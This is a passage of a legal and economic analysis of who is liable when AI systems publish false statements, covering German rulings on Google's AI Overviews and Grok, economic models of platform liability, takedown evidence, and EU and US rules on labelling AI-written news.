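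Later overviews were different, and even warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company. Google argued that this made an injunction unnecessary. The judges disagreed, because Google had not signed an undertaking with a penalty attached and could not rule out that its software would produce the false text again. James Keene's experience supports their caution, since he alleges that Google's false statement about his life sentence returned a year after he first complained.

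### Why the judges held Google directly responsible

Google's main defence was that it runs a search engine. In 2018 the BGH had held that search engines need not check the pages they list and must act only when a complaint shows an obvious violation. The court reasoned that a search engine can rarely investigate a dispute because it has no contact with the people who write the pages, and that a general duty to check would threaten a service without which the internet is barely usable.

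The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to an overview. They regarded the text as a new statement in Google's own words, with a structure that none of the linked pages had. The overview answered the question, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do. Most importantly, it contained claims that none of the pages made. The judges found Google responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and controlled its algorithms. Eugene Volokh has made a similar argument in the United States, that a company is the provider of whatever its model composes.

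Google could also have checked the text without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the linked pages. It could clearly do this once somebody had complained about a particular overview. Checking the overviews for every search would be harder, although the judges suggested that automated controls might be enough. Google said at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but gave no evidence. On the second reason, the judges pointed out that people can navigate the internet with ordinary search results and do not need the overviews.

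Google also argued that users can see the source links and know that they should not trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. German courts hold a publisher responsible for a headline that makes a complete statement, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview also made sense on its own and had no warning that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the feature would be far less useful if everyone had to check all the links. Google faces the same difficulty when it relies on disclaimers in American courts.

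The search term does not seem to have helped Google either, although typing "scam" invites a negative answer. In a 2025 copyright case, the same court held that an operator can escape responsibility for its language model's output if the user provoked it, but that simple prompts do not count as provocation (LG München I, 2025). The search was a very simple prompt, consisting of a shop's name and a word that Google itself suggested.

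German law gives opinions more protection than factual claims, and the judges classed the statement about dubious practices as an opinion. But they gave it little weight because an algorithm had produced it, so it expressed nobody's conviction, and because Google's interest in publishing it was mainly commercial. The opinion also rested on false facts.

The publishers won only in part. The judges refused to ban a claim that the shop worked with a debt collector, which they did not consider damaging in itself. They also refused to ban the statement that the shop sold subscriptions dubiously and collected debts, because they found that neither overview contained it. That finding is odd, since the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends by warning readers about a known scheme that does exactly this.

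### Who could the publishers have sued?

Google wanted the court to limit its duty to obvious violations, as for ordinary search results. The judges replied that this would leave a gap in the law. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never accused them of anything, so they would have had nobody to sue unless the falsehood was obvious. Few false accusations are obvious to a company that knows nothing about the business concerned, so this gap would affect most victims of invented claims.

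The argument convincingly shows that Google must investigate a complaint even if the falsehood is not obvious. It does not show that Google should be responsible before anyone complains, although its place in the judgment suggests that it does. The judges recognised this and wrote that it might be worth considering a rule under which the duty to check begins with a complaint. They did not have to decide, because the publishers had complained twice and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources.

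The court then concluded that Google was a direct disturber and could not rely on the hosting exemption, because it had done more than store other people's information. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* says the court's reasons together dismantle Google's liability shield in Germany. That overstates the effect on ordinary search results, which the judges left under the BGH's rule. Losing the exemption also mattered little in this case, because the publishers wanted an injunction, which courts can grant even against an immune host.

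The argument about missing defendants also does not extend easily to a finished article that somebody else supplied. The Munich judges were concerned with victims who have no claim against any other author. Dave Fanning could sue BNN, although it may be unable to pay him, so the judges' reasoning would not by itself make MSN responsible for BNN's words.

### The appeal

The Munich order is a preliminary injunction, but each breach can cost Google up to €250,000. Full proceedings may still follow, according to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*. Google told a technology news site that it would appeal and that the case concerned only "specific and narrow errors", according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*.

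No appeal ruling has been reported. Under German procedure, an appeal against a preliminary injunction ends at the higher regional court, so the BGH could settle the matter only if the parties also litigate a full case. The appeal judges could uphold the order because Google had ignored a justified complaint, without deciding what Google must do before it receives one.

### A perfume company's complaint in Berlin

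In the Berlin trade mark case, a company in a perfume group objected to Google's answers when people asked for "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate expensive ones. AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, a chatbot that answers from search results, listed imitations of the company's brands and linked to the shops that sold them. The company argued that Google was using its trade marks to advertise the imitations.

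LG Berlin II (2026) rejected the application on 1 June. Under EU law a company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use. The judges held that Google did neither, because it had summarised other people's web pages, which already compared the imitations with the originals, and it received no payment for the links. Google showed paid advertisements for imitations above some overviews, but the judges thought these no different from advertisements beside ordinary search results.

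The Berlin judges also wrote that Google did not present the texts as its own or adopt them. In their view, even if the text did not refer to its sources, a reasonable user would understand that the AI summarises search results and would not expect Google to create content. They considered that the AI's answer depended only on which published information matched the user's question.

The Berlin court had no reason to decide what Google must do when it receives a complaint, because the perfume company had made clear that it was not objecting to a failure to act after notice. The judgment also never discusses the hosting exemption. The Decoder reports that the court gave Google only limited liability, as an indirect contributor, but the judgment does not go that far.

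### Grok's posts and a clinic's chatbot

On 6 August 2025, the account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied to an X user with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on public money. One was Campact, a campaigning association that, according to the post, received a high share of its income from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any government money, directly or indirectly.

LG Hamburg (2025) banned the statement by preliminary injunction in September. The judges held that xAI had adopted Grok's posts by presenting them on an account it ran. They did not accept that readers discount a post because an AI wrote it, since Grok had described its statements as based on facts. The order is a weak precedent because its reasons run to only a few sentences and xAI, though invited to respond, submitted nothing to show that the claim was true. But Grok's post is closer to a portal's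 AI headline than an overview is, because the post stayed online under the operator's name for everyone to read.

In May 2026, a higher court ruled similarly under unfair competition law. A German medical practice's website chatbot had credited the managing directors with specialist titles that did not exist. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the practice's argument that the chatbot was a third party. According to the law firm CMS, the practice would have been responsible even if it had given the chatbot only correct data. The case did not involve an aggregator, and the false titles promoted the practice's own services, which made it easier to hold the practice responsible.

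In September 2025, the Frankfurt regional court refused to ban a Google AI Overview about a surgical procedure, after a group of doctors had sued Google under competition law. The judges did not consider the overview false when read as a whole, so the decision gives little guidance on who would have been responsible if it had been.

### Do the Munich and Berlin rulings conflict?

The law firm SKW Schwarz argues in *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) that both courts faced essentially the same question of when a platform must treat an AI feature's output as its own statement. The firm is right about the reasoning, but the results are compatible. Google can be the author of a sentence about perfume without using the perfume's trade mark to sell anything, as can a newspaper that compares two perfumes.

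The courts disagree about how users understand an overview and what determines its content. The Munich judges thought that an overview appears to be a complete answer from Google, and that Google controls it through its algorithms. The Berlin judges thought that users see a digest of other people's pages, and that those pages determine the content. Both courts were describing the same product, and neither ruling binds the other court.

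The Berlin description fits only an overview that stays close to its sources, because an answer containing a claim that nobody published cannot depend exclusively on published information. In Munich, no page had linked the publishers to the two companies. If the Berlin judges had considered an invented accusation, they would have needed a different reason to conclude that it was not Google's. The Munich reasoning has a weakness when a source did make the accusation. If the law firm's warning had accused the publishers, an overview repeating the accusation would still have been in Google's own words, but the publishers could have sued the law firm.

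Google can therefore use the Berlin judgment in its appeal to argue that users recognise when they are reading a summary. The judgment helps much less with the invented links, which are the main reason Google lost.

### A portal that shortens one article

A German portal that runs a single supplier's article through its model is in a different position from Google because it summarises only one source. How the model changes the article will probably matter most.

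If the software displays only the first two sentences, the text resembles the short extracts under ordinary search results, which the Munich judges contrasted with the overview. Shortening the article this way would probably not make the portal a direct disturber, although the portal might still lose the hosting exemption because it played an active role in choosing the article.

If the model faithfully rewords a false report, the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the supplier wrongly states that a dentist has been convicted of fraud, and the portal's model writes "Court finds dentist guilty of fraud". The wording is the portal's, and the Munich judges found that sufficient for some of the lesser accusations in their case. Google had argued that these came from customer reviews, but the judges replied that it had adopted the complaints by turning them into statements that no review contained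 in that form. However, the overview had also turned individual complaints into a description of how the company operated, and a faithful headline does nothing comparable. The dentist could sue the supplier, which made the accusation, and the Berlin judges would presumably not have regarded the headline as the portal's own content.

The portal has hardly any defence if its model changes the meaning. If the article reported that the dentist was a witness and the headline calls her guilty, she can sue only the portal, because the supplier never made the accusation. Readers may never open the article, and under the front-page rule the portal cannot rely on the article being correct. Checking would also have been easier for the portal than for Google, which would have had to compare each overview with several pages. The portal only had to compare one headline with one article, and it could have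 asked its supplier if the article was unclear.

The BGH's 2013 ruling required Google to prevent similar violations. If a portal's software writes a new headline each time the page loads or the article is updated, deleting a false headline after a complaint would therefore not be enough. The portal would need to block the false claim or write that headline by hand.

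## What would each liability rule lead platforms and their suppliers to do?

A court or legislature could apply any of four liability rules to a portal that carries machine-written articles. Under full immunity, the portal never pays for a supplier's libel. Under notice-based liability, it pays only if it leaves an article up after someone complains. The Munich judges thought that Google's duty to check its AI Overviews might reasonably begin only with a complaint. Under negligence, the portal pays only if it failed to check as a reasonable publisher would. Under strict liability, it pays for every libel it carries, however careful it was.

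Under each rule, a different choice is cheapest for the portal. Economists have studied this mostly for counterfeit goods, scam advertisers and computer viruses, so their results need some adapting to news. Most of these economists see little reason to make a platform pay if victims can recover from whoever caused the harm. The case is much stronger if nobody can find the culprit or the culprit has no money.

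### Who can prevent a libel most cheaply?

The supplier can usually check a story more easily than the platform can. A news site whose software has summarised a court record can compare the summary with the record, whereas a portal that receives only the article would have to find the record first. One check by the supplier also protects the readers of every portal that buys the article. The person defamed knows at once that the story is false, but rarely sees it before publication.

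Lichtman and Posner (2004), in *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, use a delivery driver to explain why the law can often leave liability with whoever caused the harm. Suppose the driver can pay for any accident. If it is worthwhile for his employer to inspect the van every morning, the two will agree on inspections, because the driver would otherwise face the damages or demand higher wages for the risk. Similarly, a supplier that can pay damages will check its own articles, or pay the portal to check them if that is cheaper.

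The arrangement fails if the driver has no money, because his employer can leave the liability with him and most of the harm goes uncompensated. Lichtman and Posner would then consider making the employer liable, either because it may be able to prevent accidents or because the cost may lead it to make fewer deliveries if accidents are unavoidable. Both reasons apply to a portal. It can ask who edits the copy, read a sample and hold back crime reports, and it can buy fewer articles if libels still get through.

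A company's ability to prevent harm does not always justify holding it liable. Lichtman and Posner point out that a telephone company could catch crank callers by monitoring calling patterns, but the monitoring would invade customers' privacy and interfere with legitimate calls. However, they would give little weight to a company's lack of control if the company chose it, as a portal does when it signs a contract giving it no right to hold back an article.

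Courts can also discourage care by basing liability on whether a platform edits its content. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, criticise the judges in the CompuServe and Prodigy cases for using this test, which rewarded services that did nothing. They would instead ask what a platform could do at reasonable cost. The EU's AGCOM ruling has a similar drawback to Prodigy, since a platform that shares revenue can lose the hosting exemption by reviewing its partners.

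A portal has some commercial reason to care about accuracy, because readers who keep finding mistakes may leave. But readers do not bear most of the harm from a libel. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) shows that if customers understand the risk of a bad product and bear all of it themselves, they pay less for it, so the platform loses money even without a lawsuit. That pressure disappears if the harm falls on other people, such as the Ohio dentist, who may never have used the portal that called her a fraudster.

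### What changes when the supplier cannot pay?

A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what a court orders. *The Law and Economics of Online Republication* (Perry 2021) gives an example of how this weakens the incentive to check a post. A writer's post has a 20% chance of doing $1,000 of harm, and an $80 check would halve that chance. The check is worthwhile because it prevents $100 of expected harm. But if the writer has only $300, the check lowers the expected award from $60 to $30, so the writer would spend $80 to save $30.

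Perry nevertheless thinks that normally only the person who first published a libel should be liable, because splitting the damages weakens each party's incentive to prevent libel. Suppose a solvent supplier faces $20 in expected damages per article and could avoid $16 of it by spending $5 to check the article. If the law split every award equally among the supplier, two portals and a social network, checking would save the supplier only $4, so it would stop checking.

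Perry makes exceptions when the original publisher cannot be identified or cannot pay a judgment, and would then let the victim sue those who republished directly from it. The article concerns people who share posts, not platforms, but the exceptions fit a portal that buys from an untraceable site. By the same reasoning, the outcome for the Blumenthals seems less harsh than it first looks, because although AOL was immune, they could still sue Matt Drudge, whose identity was known. Dave Fanning can identify BNN Breaking, but it may have no money left to pay him damages.

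Hua and Spier model a platform that cannot tell careful businesses from harmful ones without an audit. If the harmful ones must pay for all the damage they do, they stay away, and holding the platform liable adds nothing. If they are judgment-proof, liability gives the platform a reason to charge more or pay for audits.

A portal that charges its suppliers more can drive out the careful ones before the careless ones. A careful supplier might make $3 per article and libel somebody in one article in 10,000, while a careless one makes $6, because it employs no editors, and libels somebody in one article in 1,000. If neither ever pays damages, a portal that charges suppliers more, or pays them less, will lose the careful one first. The careless supplier is less profitable than the careful one only if suppliers have to pay more than about $3,300 per libel. Below that figure, the portal has to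 audit suppliers to screen out the careless one, because raising its charges won't.

The model also implies that the portal should sometimes pay less than the full harm. If each libel does $20,000 of harm and the careless supplier pays nothing, the best award against the portal is $17,000. A portal deciding whether to block the careless supplier ignores the profit the supplier would lose, so full liability would make it audit too much. That conclusion depends on counting the careless supplier's profit as a benefit to society. Someone who gives no weight to money saved by not checking accusations would set the award at $20,000.

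Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, reaches a less favourable result on platform liability for online marketplaces. It is less likely to help consumers when sellers cannot pay damages, although it does more good if the platform invests in screening them. In both models, much depends on whether screening works. Screening probably can work for news, at least roughly. Jean-Marc Manach identified thousands of AI-written sites partly by checking whether their journalists existed, and a portal could do the same before signing a contract.

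### A worked example

Suppose a portal takes 100,000 articles a month from a supplier that nobody can sue. One article in 1,000 is defamatory and does $20,000 of harm, an average of $20 per article. The portal could check every article for $5 each and catch 80% of the libels. It earns $6 per article, and readers gain $13 from each. Removing an article after a complaint prevents 40% of the harm, because most of the damage has already happened by then.

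The feed's value to society is what the portal earns plus what readers gain, minus the harm and the cost of checking. The table gives this value per article, first for this supplier and then for a better one that makes one defamatory error in 10,000 articles.

| Rule | One libel in 1,000 articles | One libel in 10,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Portal carries the feed unchecked: −$1 | Portal carries the feed unchecked: +$17 |
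| Notice-based liability | Portal carries it unchecked and removes articles on complaint: +$7 | Same: +$17.80 |
| Negligence | Portal checks and carries the feed: +$10 | Portal carries it unchecked: +$17 |
| Strict liability | Portal drops the feed: $0 | Portal carries it unchecked, removes articles on complaint and pays victims: +$17.80 |

With the worse supplier, an immune portal earns $6 per article from a feed that does more harm than good, and it has no reason to spend $5 on checking. Notice-based liability gives it a reason to remove libels once people complain, which prevents $8 of harm per article. It still has no reason to check in advance.

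Under negligence, a court would compare the $5 cost of checking with the $16 of harm it prevents, and conclude that a reasonable portal would check. If the portal checks, it keeps $1 per article and owes nothing for the libels it misses. If it doesn't check, it earns $6 per article but faces $20 in damages.

Strict liability does worse here because the portal also pays for the libels that its checks miss. Even after checking, it owes $4 per article and loses $3. Removing articles on complaint would only reduce the loss to $1.40, so the portal drops the feed. The portal receives none of the $13 that readers gain, so its decision leaves society $10 per article worse off than under negligence.

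The better supplier's articles cause only $2 of harm each. Checking every article would prevent $1.60 of that harm but cost $5, so a sensible court would not require it. If a court did, the value of the feed would fall from $17 to $13.60. The four rules now differ by only 80 cents, and the choice among them mainly affects who bears the remaining loss. Under strict liability the portal bears it, while under the other rules the people defamed bear most or all of it.

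Reasonable care would probably include responding to complaints. If so, a negligence rule yields $11.60 with the worse supplier and $17.80 with the better one, so it does at least as well as any other rule in both cases.

### How robust is the case for negligence?

The advantage of negligence depends on the small profit, $100,000 a month, that the portal keeps after checking the worse supplier's articles. About 20 libels a month still get through. If each one led to a claim that cost more than $5,000 to defend, the portal would do better to drop the feed, even if it won every time. Spier and Van Loo cite estimates that victims typically receive less than half of what defendants pay, and the rest goes to lawyers and administration. How early a judge can dismiss a weak claim therefore matters to a small portal, and it was the main concern of the Ninth Circuit's critics.

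Judges can also get the standard wrong, and a portal unsure what "reasonable" means may remove more than it needs to. Spier and Van Loo note that the model in *An Economic Model of Intermediary Liability* (Grimmelmann and Zhang, 2023) suggests that both negligence and strict liability can lead platforms to remove too much.

Strict liability has advantages that the table does not show. A court need not decide what care was reasonable, so each case is simpler, although there are likely to be more of them. Strict liability also makes the portal consider the harm that remains after it has taken care. Suppose that readers gained only $1 per article from the worse supplier's feed, as they might from clickbait. Even after checking, the feed would then cost society $2 per article. A portal liable only for negligence would still carry the feed because it would earn $1, whereas a strictly liable portal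 would rightly drop it.

Strict liability also gives the portal a reason to look for cheaper checks, because it pays for any libel it misses. Suppose software could pick out the tenth of articles that accuse a named person or business, and that these included all the libels. Checking only those would cost 50 cents per article, averaged over the whole feed. These checks would be worthwhile even for the better supplier, and under strict liability the portal would keep the worse supplier's feed and earn at least $1.50 per article from it. A court applying the negligence rule would reach the same result only if someone showed it that the cheaper method existed.

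Spier and Van Loo propose reducing damages by the benefit to other users, so that platforms don't remove content whose benefits exceed its harm. In their example, a bad actor's content does 40 units of harm, gives users 15 units of benefit and earns the platform 30. The total benefit of 45 exceeds the harm, so the content should stay up. A platform that had to pay 40 in damages would remove it, but one that had to pay 25 would keep it.

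That solution works for a platform that can only keep or remove content, but not for the invented portal, which can also check articles. If courts awarded less than half the harm, the portal would keep the worse supplier's feed and pay damages, because that would be cheaper than checking. If they awarded more than half, it would drop the feed. No percentage would lead it to both check the articles and carry them.

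Lichtman and Posner would address the problem with a subsidy. They observe that restaurants bring customers to neighbouring shops, but nobody concludes that the authorities should stop enforcing the health code. A subsidy of just over $3 per article would keep the checked feed running under strict liability. But a government that paid news portals by the article would have influence over them, which is a good reason to prefer negligence.

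Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling and would accept some uses of AI becoming unprofitable if companies are held responsible for the results. Their argument is strongest for text that a platform's own model writes, since no supplier could have checked it. Even Perry's rule, which protects most republishers, would make the platform liable for that text as its original publisher. The argument is weaker for a supplier's articles, where strict liability could deprive readers of a useful feed.

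### Effects on suppliers

A supplier that nobody can sue will check its copy only if its customers insist, and an immune portal has little reason to insist. Under notice-based liability, a portal wants its supplier to answer complaints quickly, while under negligence or strict liability it will pay more for copy that is already reliable. If the supplier in the example could make the same check for $1.50 because its staff already had the court record, a strictly liable portal could cover that cost, pay damages for the remaining libels and still make 50 cents.

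The portal could also insist on a supplier that can pay damages. In the CompuServe case, the newsletter's publisher had accepted responsibility for its contents in a contract with the separate company that ran the forum, but such a promise is of little use if the publisher can't pay. A portal facing liability would therefore also want insurance or a deposit. Small honest suppliers might not be able to afford either, and could lose customers to established publishers.

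Liability may affect original reporting too. Jeon, Lefouili and Madio (2021), in *Platform Liability and Innovation*, model a marketplace with innovators and imitators, in which nobody can sue an imitator and the platform avoids liability by screening sellers and removing infringing products. Removing imitations helps innovators by reducing competition, but it can also hurt them because buyers who liked the cheaper copies may leave the platform. In the model, innovation rises if few buyers leave and falls if many do.

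BNN, which paraphrased other outlets' articles, resembled the imitator in the model. If portals dropped such sites, newspapers would face fewer copies of their work, and most readers would probably stay because the originals would still be available. The model understates the benefit of removal because its buyers know they are buying an imitation, whereas BNN's readers had no such warning, and because its buyers' purchases do not damage a third person's reputation.

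*The Impact of AI and Digital Platforms on the Information Ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models news producers that earn money when people visit their sites. AI takes away some of those visits and changes the cost of producing misinformation. Without adequate regulation, the amount of truthful information may fall and the share of misinformation may rise. This is a theoretical possibility, and the regulation the paper considers combines accountability with content moderation and copyright protection, so the paper does not show how much a liability rule could achieve alone.

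A rule that applied only to machine-written articles would give suppliers a reason to hide their use of AI. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), a model of platforms that detect AI content imperfectly, starts from the premise that creators decide whether to disclose AI use based on how they expect audiences and platforms to react. A rule that depended on whether anyone had checked the article would avoid that problem and also cover careless human writing.

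### Does liability lead platforms to remove lawful content?

The main objection to every rule except immunity is collateral censorship, in which a service removes lawful content because it fears liability for other people's speech. Chief Judge Wilkinson warned in Zeran that notice-based liability would give services "a natural incentive simply to remove messages" whenever someone complained.

The worked example supports Wilkinson. When a complaint arrives, the portal can expect to earn perhaps $2.40 more from the article, and it risks $8,000 in damages if the complaint is justified. It is better off removing the article unless the chance that the complaint is justified is below about one in 3,300. Investigating would almost certainly cost more than $2.40, so a company or politician could get an accurate report taken down just by writing a plausible letter.

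Spier and Van Loo reply that platforms have reason not to remove too much because they depend on people using them. That is persuasive for large-scale removal, but few readers would miss a single article. Lichtman and Posner say that the objection describes an ordinary case of a business whose customers benefit other people, and that reducing the business's duty of care is the wrong response. But the subsidy they propose for internet subscribers would give a portal little reason to keep one troublesome story.

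A better reply is that a notice rule can require more than a complaint. Under the EU's rule, a report counts only if it makes the illegality reasonably clear, which already removes some of the incentive that worried Wilkinson. Spier and Van Loo suggest that platforms could also be required to notify users and let them appeal before removing their content. A portal would then have to ask the supplier for its evidence. The delay would let more people read a libel, so a limit of a day or two would be sensible.

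The loss of lawful content also has to be weighed against the libels removed. In the example, removing articles on complaint prevents $800,000 of harm a month. If an accurate report of wrongdoing benefits the public as much as a libel harms its victim, the gain would disappear once the portal removed about as many accurate reports as libels. That could happen if people with something to hide complained more often than people who had been wronged.

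### What happened with copyright notices

The best evidence on notice-based liability comes from copyright. American law protects online services from copyright claims over what their users post if they remove material promptly after a complaint and meet certain other conditions. It also protects them when they remove lawful material in good faith. The incentives are therefore close to those Wilkinson described.

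*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) reports three studies, one based on interviews and surveys and two on takedown notices. The largest sample was about 1,800 requests, chosen to represent the 108 million that Google Search received over six months in 2013, according to *Karaganis and Urban (2015)*, an entry in Copyright Evidence's database of copyright research. The researchers looked at the material each request complained about, which perhaps neither the sender nor Google had done.

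According to TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, about 28% of the takedown requests studied were questionable. Google was acting on 97.5% of all requests, so even if every request it refused was questionable, it still acted on about nine in ten of the questionable ones. Karaganis said that human senders made more mistakes on average than software did. He thought automation caused trouble because it produced too many notices to review properly.

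A notice could have defects that made it "questionable" even if the material it targeted was unlawful, so the study cannot show how many lawful pages Google removed, although the number was probably large. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices came from Lumen, a public archive whose contents are mostly requests sent to Google, so the 28% does not describe takedown notices in general. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but Urban and colleagues themselves distinguished large services that use automated systems from those that handle notices by other means.

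CREATe, a British copyright research centre, cites a 2006 study by Urban and Laura Quilter that counted 734 notices to Google from a period beginning in March 2002. In 2013, a system designed for a few hundred complaints a year had to handle about 600,000 a day.

Research has concentrated on wrongful removal. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) lists many such studies, but the list's compiler notes that academics and advocates with an interest in free expression conducted many of them. The compiler hoped for more data from defamation claimants and other victims, including data on services that ignored valid notices. Without such data, nobody can calculate whether notice-based liability leads platforms to remove more lawful content than unlawful content.

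### FOSTA

Liability can lead a service to drop a whole category of content as well as individual items. In 2018 the US Congress narrowed Section 230 with FOSTA, a law that exposed websites to certain claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking and prostitution. Within days of Congress passing it, Craigslist closed its US personal ads section, including ordinary dating ads.

FOSTA did not introduce strict liability. Its new criminal offence requires an intention to promote or facilitate prostitution, so a website that merely failed to notice an illegal advertisement should have had a defence. Craigslist closed its personals section anyway, presumably because it earned little from the advertisements and could not be sure how courts would treat it. The hypothetical portal dropped its feed for similar reasons.

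One company's decision is limited evidence. It does not show how many lawful advertisements disappeared from the internet as a whole or whether trafficking became less common. Craigslist also faced possible criminal charges, which would deter a company much more than a libel claim that its insurer might pay.

### How much of this applies to purchased AI news?

How services respond to copyright notices is a reasonable guide to how a portal would respond to a complaint about one article, because in both cases the service loses nothing by removing the material. It is a poor guide to how many mistakes the portal would make. In a copyright dispute, someone can often compare the two works, but the truth of an accusation usually depends on facts outside the article, so a portal may find a libel complaint harder to assess than Google found a copyright notice.

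On the other hand, a portal would receive far fewer complaints. The hypothetical portal carries about 100 libels a month, and even if several times as many people complained, a small team could read every letter. The automated notices that overwhelmed Google came from large entertainment companies protecting thousands of works. Most people defamed by a news story will write once or have a lawyer write.

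Removing an article from a portal also silences less speech than deleting a user's post. The supplier still has its own site and sells articles in bulk, so it loses little income and no means of personal expression. Readers may lose something important, particularly if the article was the only accurate account of a local scandal, but a site that paraphrases other outlets is unlikely to have been the only source.

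FOSTA is probably the more useful comparison for negligence and strict liability, because a portal can end a contract much as Craigslist closed a section. The effect on lawful speech would depend on what replaced the feed. A portal that moved to a supplier with editors would still publish court reports, though perhaps fewer. A small-town portal might find no such supplier it could afford, and its readers would then lose the accurate reports along with the false ones.

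The contract also gives a portal a way to respond that a social network usually lacks. A network that receives a complaint about an anonymous post may have nobody to ask. A portal can require its supplier to produce the court record within a day, withhold payment if the supplier fails, and end the contract after repeated failures. If the supplier produces the record, the portal has a good reason to keep an accurate article up.

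## What checks do current laws, bills and platform rules require?

No law in force in the European Union or the United States specifically requires an aggregator to check a machine-written article for accuracy before showing it. The closest European rule lets the company that ran the model choose between having a person check the article and labelling it as AI-written. New York's legislature has passed a labelling rule that still needs the governor's signature. Several bills in Congress would remove some or all of Section 230's protection, but they would not specify what must be checked.

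The table shows the position on 5 December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Who must do what | If they do not | Effect on immunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) (EU) | Applies since 2 August 2026 | Whoever ran the model labels the text, or has a person review it and someone take responsibility | Fine | None |
| Media Freedom Act, Article 18 (EU) | Applies since August 2025 | News outlets declare that people review their AI content | Outlet loses advance warning of removals | None |
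| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Applies from 9 December 2026 | Makers of products, including software, answer for defects | Damages, but not for reputation | None |
| AB 316 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | No duty to check | Defendants cannot blame the AI's autonomy | None |
| FAIR News Act (New York) | Passed in June 2026, unsigned | News mostly made by AI carries a label | $1,000, then $5,000 per offence | None |
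| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (US) | Lapsed in January 2025 | No duty to check | Not applicable | Would have ended it where the service itself used generative AI |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Introduced in September 2025 | AI developers design safely and warn users | Damages | None directly |
| Sunset Section 230 Act (US) | Introduced in December 2025 | No duty to check | Not applicable | Would end it after two years |

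### The EU's choice between a label and a reviewer

Article 50(4) of the AI Act applies to "deployers", the people and companies that use AI systems in their work. A deployer that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems, but the law firm Cobalt notes that the disclosure duty still began on 2 August.

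The European Commission (2026) explained these conditions in guidelines dated 20 July. Matters of public interest include the administration of justice, so the false report about the Cork dentist would need either a label or a reviewer. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval by an editor who has not considered the substance do not count. By that standard, most of BNN Breaking's stories would have needed labels, because it published more than its staff could check.

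The exemption also ends if AI substantially changes the text after the review. If a portal's model summarises a newspaper's edited article, the newspaper's review does not cover the summary, so the portal must label the summary or have its own reviewer check it. The Commission's examples of text that needs a label include an AI summary, on a newspaper's website, of an article by a human author.

A news summary that a chatbot shows only to the user who asked for it does not need a label under Article 50(4), because it has not been published. The Commission does not settle whether a search engine's AI summary seen by thousands of people counts as published. Article 50(2) separately requires providers of AI systems to put a machine-readable mark in their systems' output, including summaries. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

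A portal that copies a supplier's article word for word has not used AI to write it, so the supplier has the duty to label it. The Commission only encourages platforms to preserve the machine-readable marks they receive. Labelling therefore depends on the supplier, which may be the hardest company to reach, such as a news site registered in Hong Kong that does not answer letters.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a supplier with a turnover of €1 million would face at most €30,000. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority, but a fine does not compensate the dentist.

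A supplier can comply with Article 50 and still publish libels. If it labels every article, it need not check any of them. If it relies on human review instead, it still meets the conditions for leaving out the label when its reviewer makes an honest mistake. The European Commission states that a label should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal, and that hosts must process complaints about labelled content in the usual way.

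A portal that wants to publish its own AI summaries without labels must review them and take editorial responsibility for them, which rules out the hosting exemption. The portal loses little, since a summary by its own model was unlikely to qualify anyway. Reviewing suppliers' articles in the same way would be riskier, because staff who approve an article beforehand know what it contains, and the portal could then lose the hosting exemption for that article.

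Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The European Commission released the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. One part of the code covers publishers of AI-written text, and an annex offers an optional EU icon for labels. Regulators will focus on whether signatories follow the code, and may reduce fines for those that do. Companies that have not signed must explain their own methods and can expect more requests for information.

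### What outlets declare to large platforms

The European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation adopted in 2024, gives news outlets some protection against moderation decisions by very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Under Article 18, an outlet can declare that it is editorially independent, answers to a regulator or a recognised press council, and does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. Before removing such an outlet's content for breaking the platform's terms, a platform must normally give the outlet its reasons and 24 hours to reply, according to the Commission's page *Guidelines under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA)* (2026). The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the protection also applies when a platform restricts the content's visibility.

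Platforms do not have to verify what outlets declare. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (February 2026) make the declaration a list of boxes to tick. Outlets may describe who reviews their AI content, but platforms should not reject a declaration because it comes without evidence. A platform can cancel an accepted declaration only if the outlet no longer meets the conditions. If a fact-checking organisation reports a failure to meet them, the platform should ask the relevant regulator to confirm it.

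An outlet that publishes unreviewed AI articles therefore loses a procedural advantage but can stay on the platform. The European Broadcasting Union complained in early 2026 that major platforms were delaying compliance with the EMFA, according to Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections*.

The declarations may be more useful as evidence. Platforms should publish them so that a person defamed by an outlet that ticked the box can ask in court who reviewed the story. An outlet that could not answer would have trouble proving that it took reasonable care.

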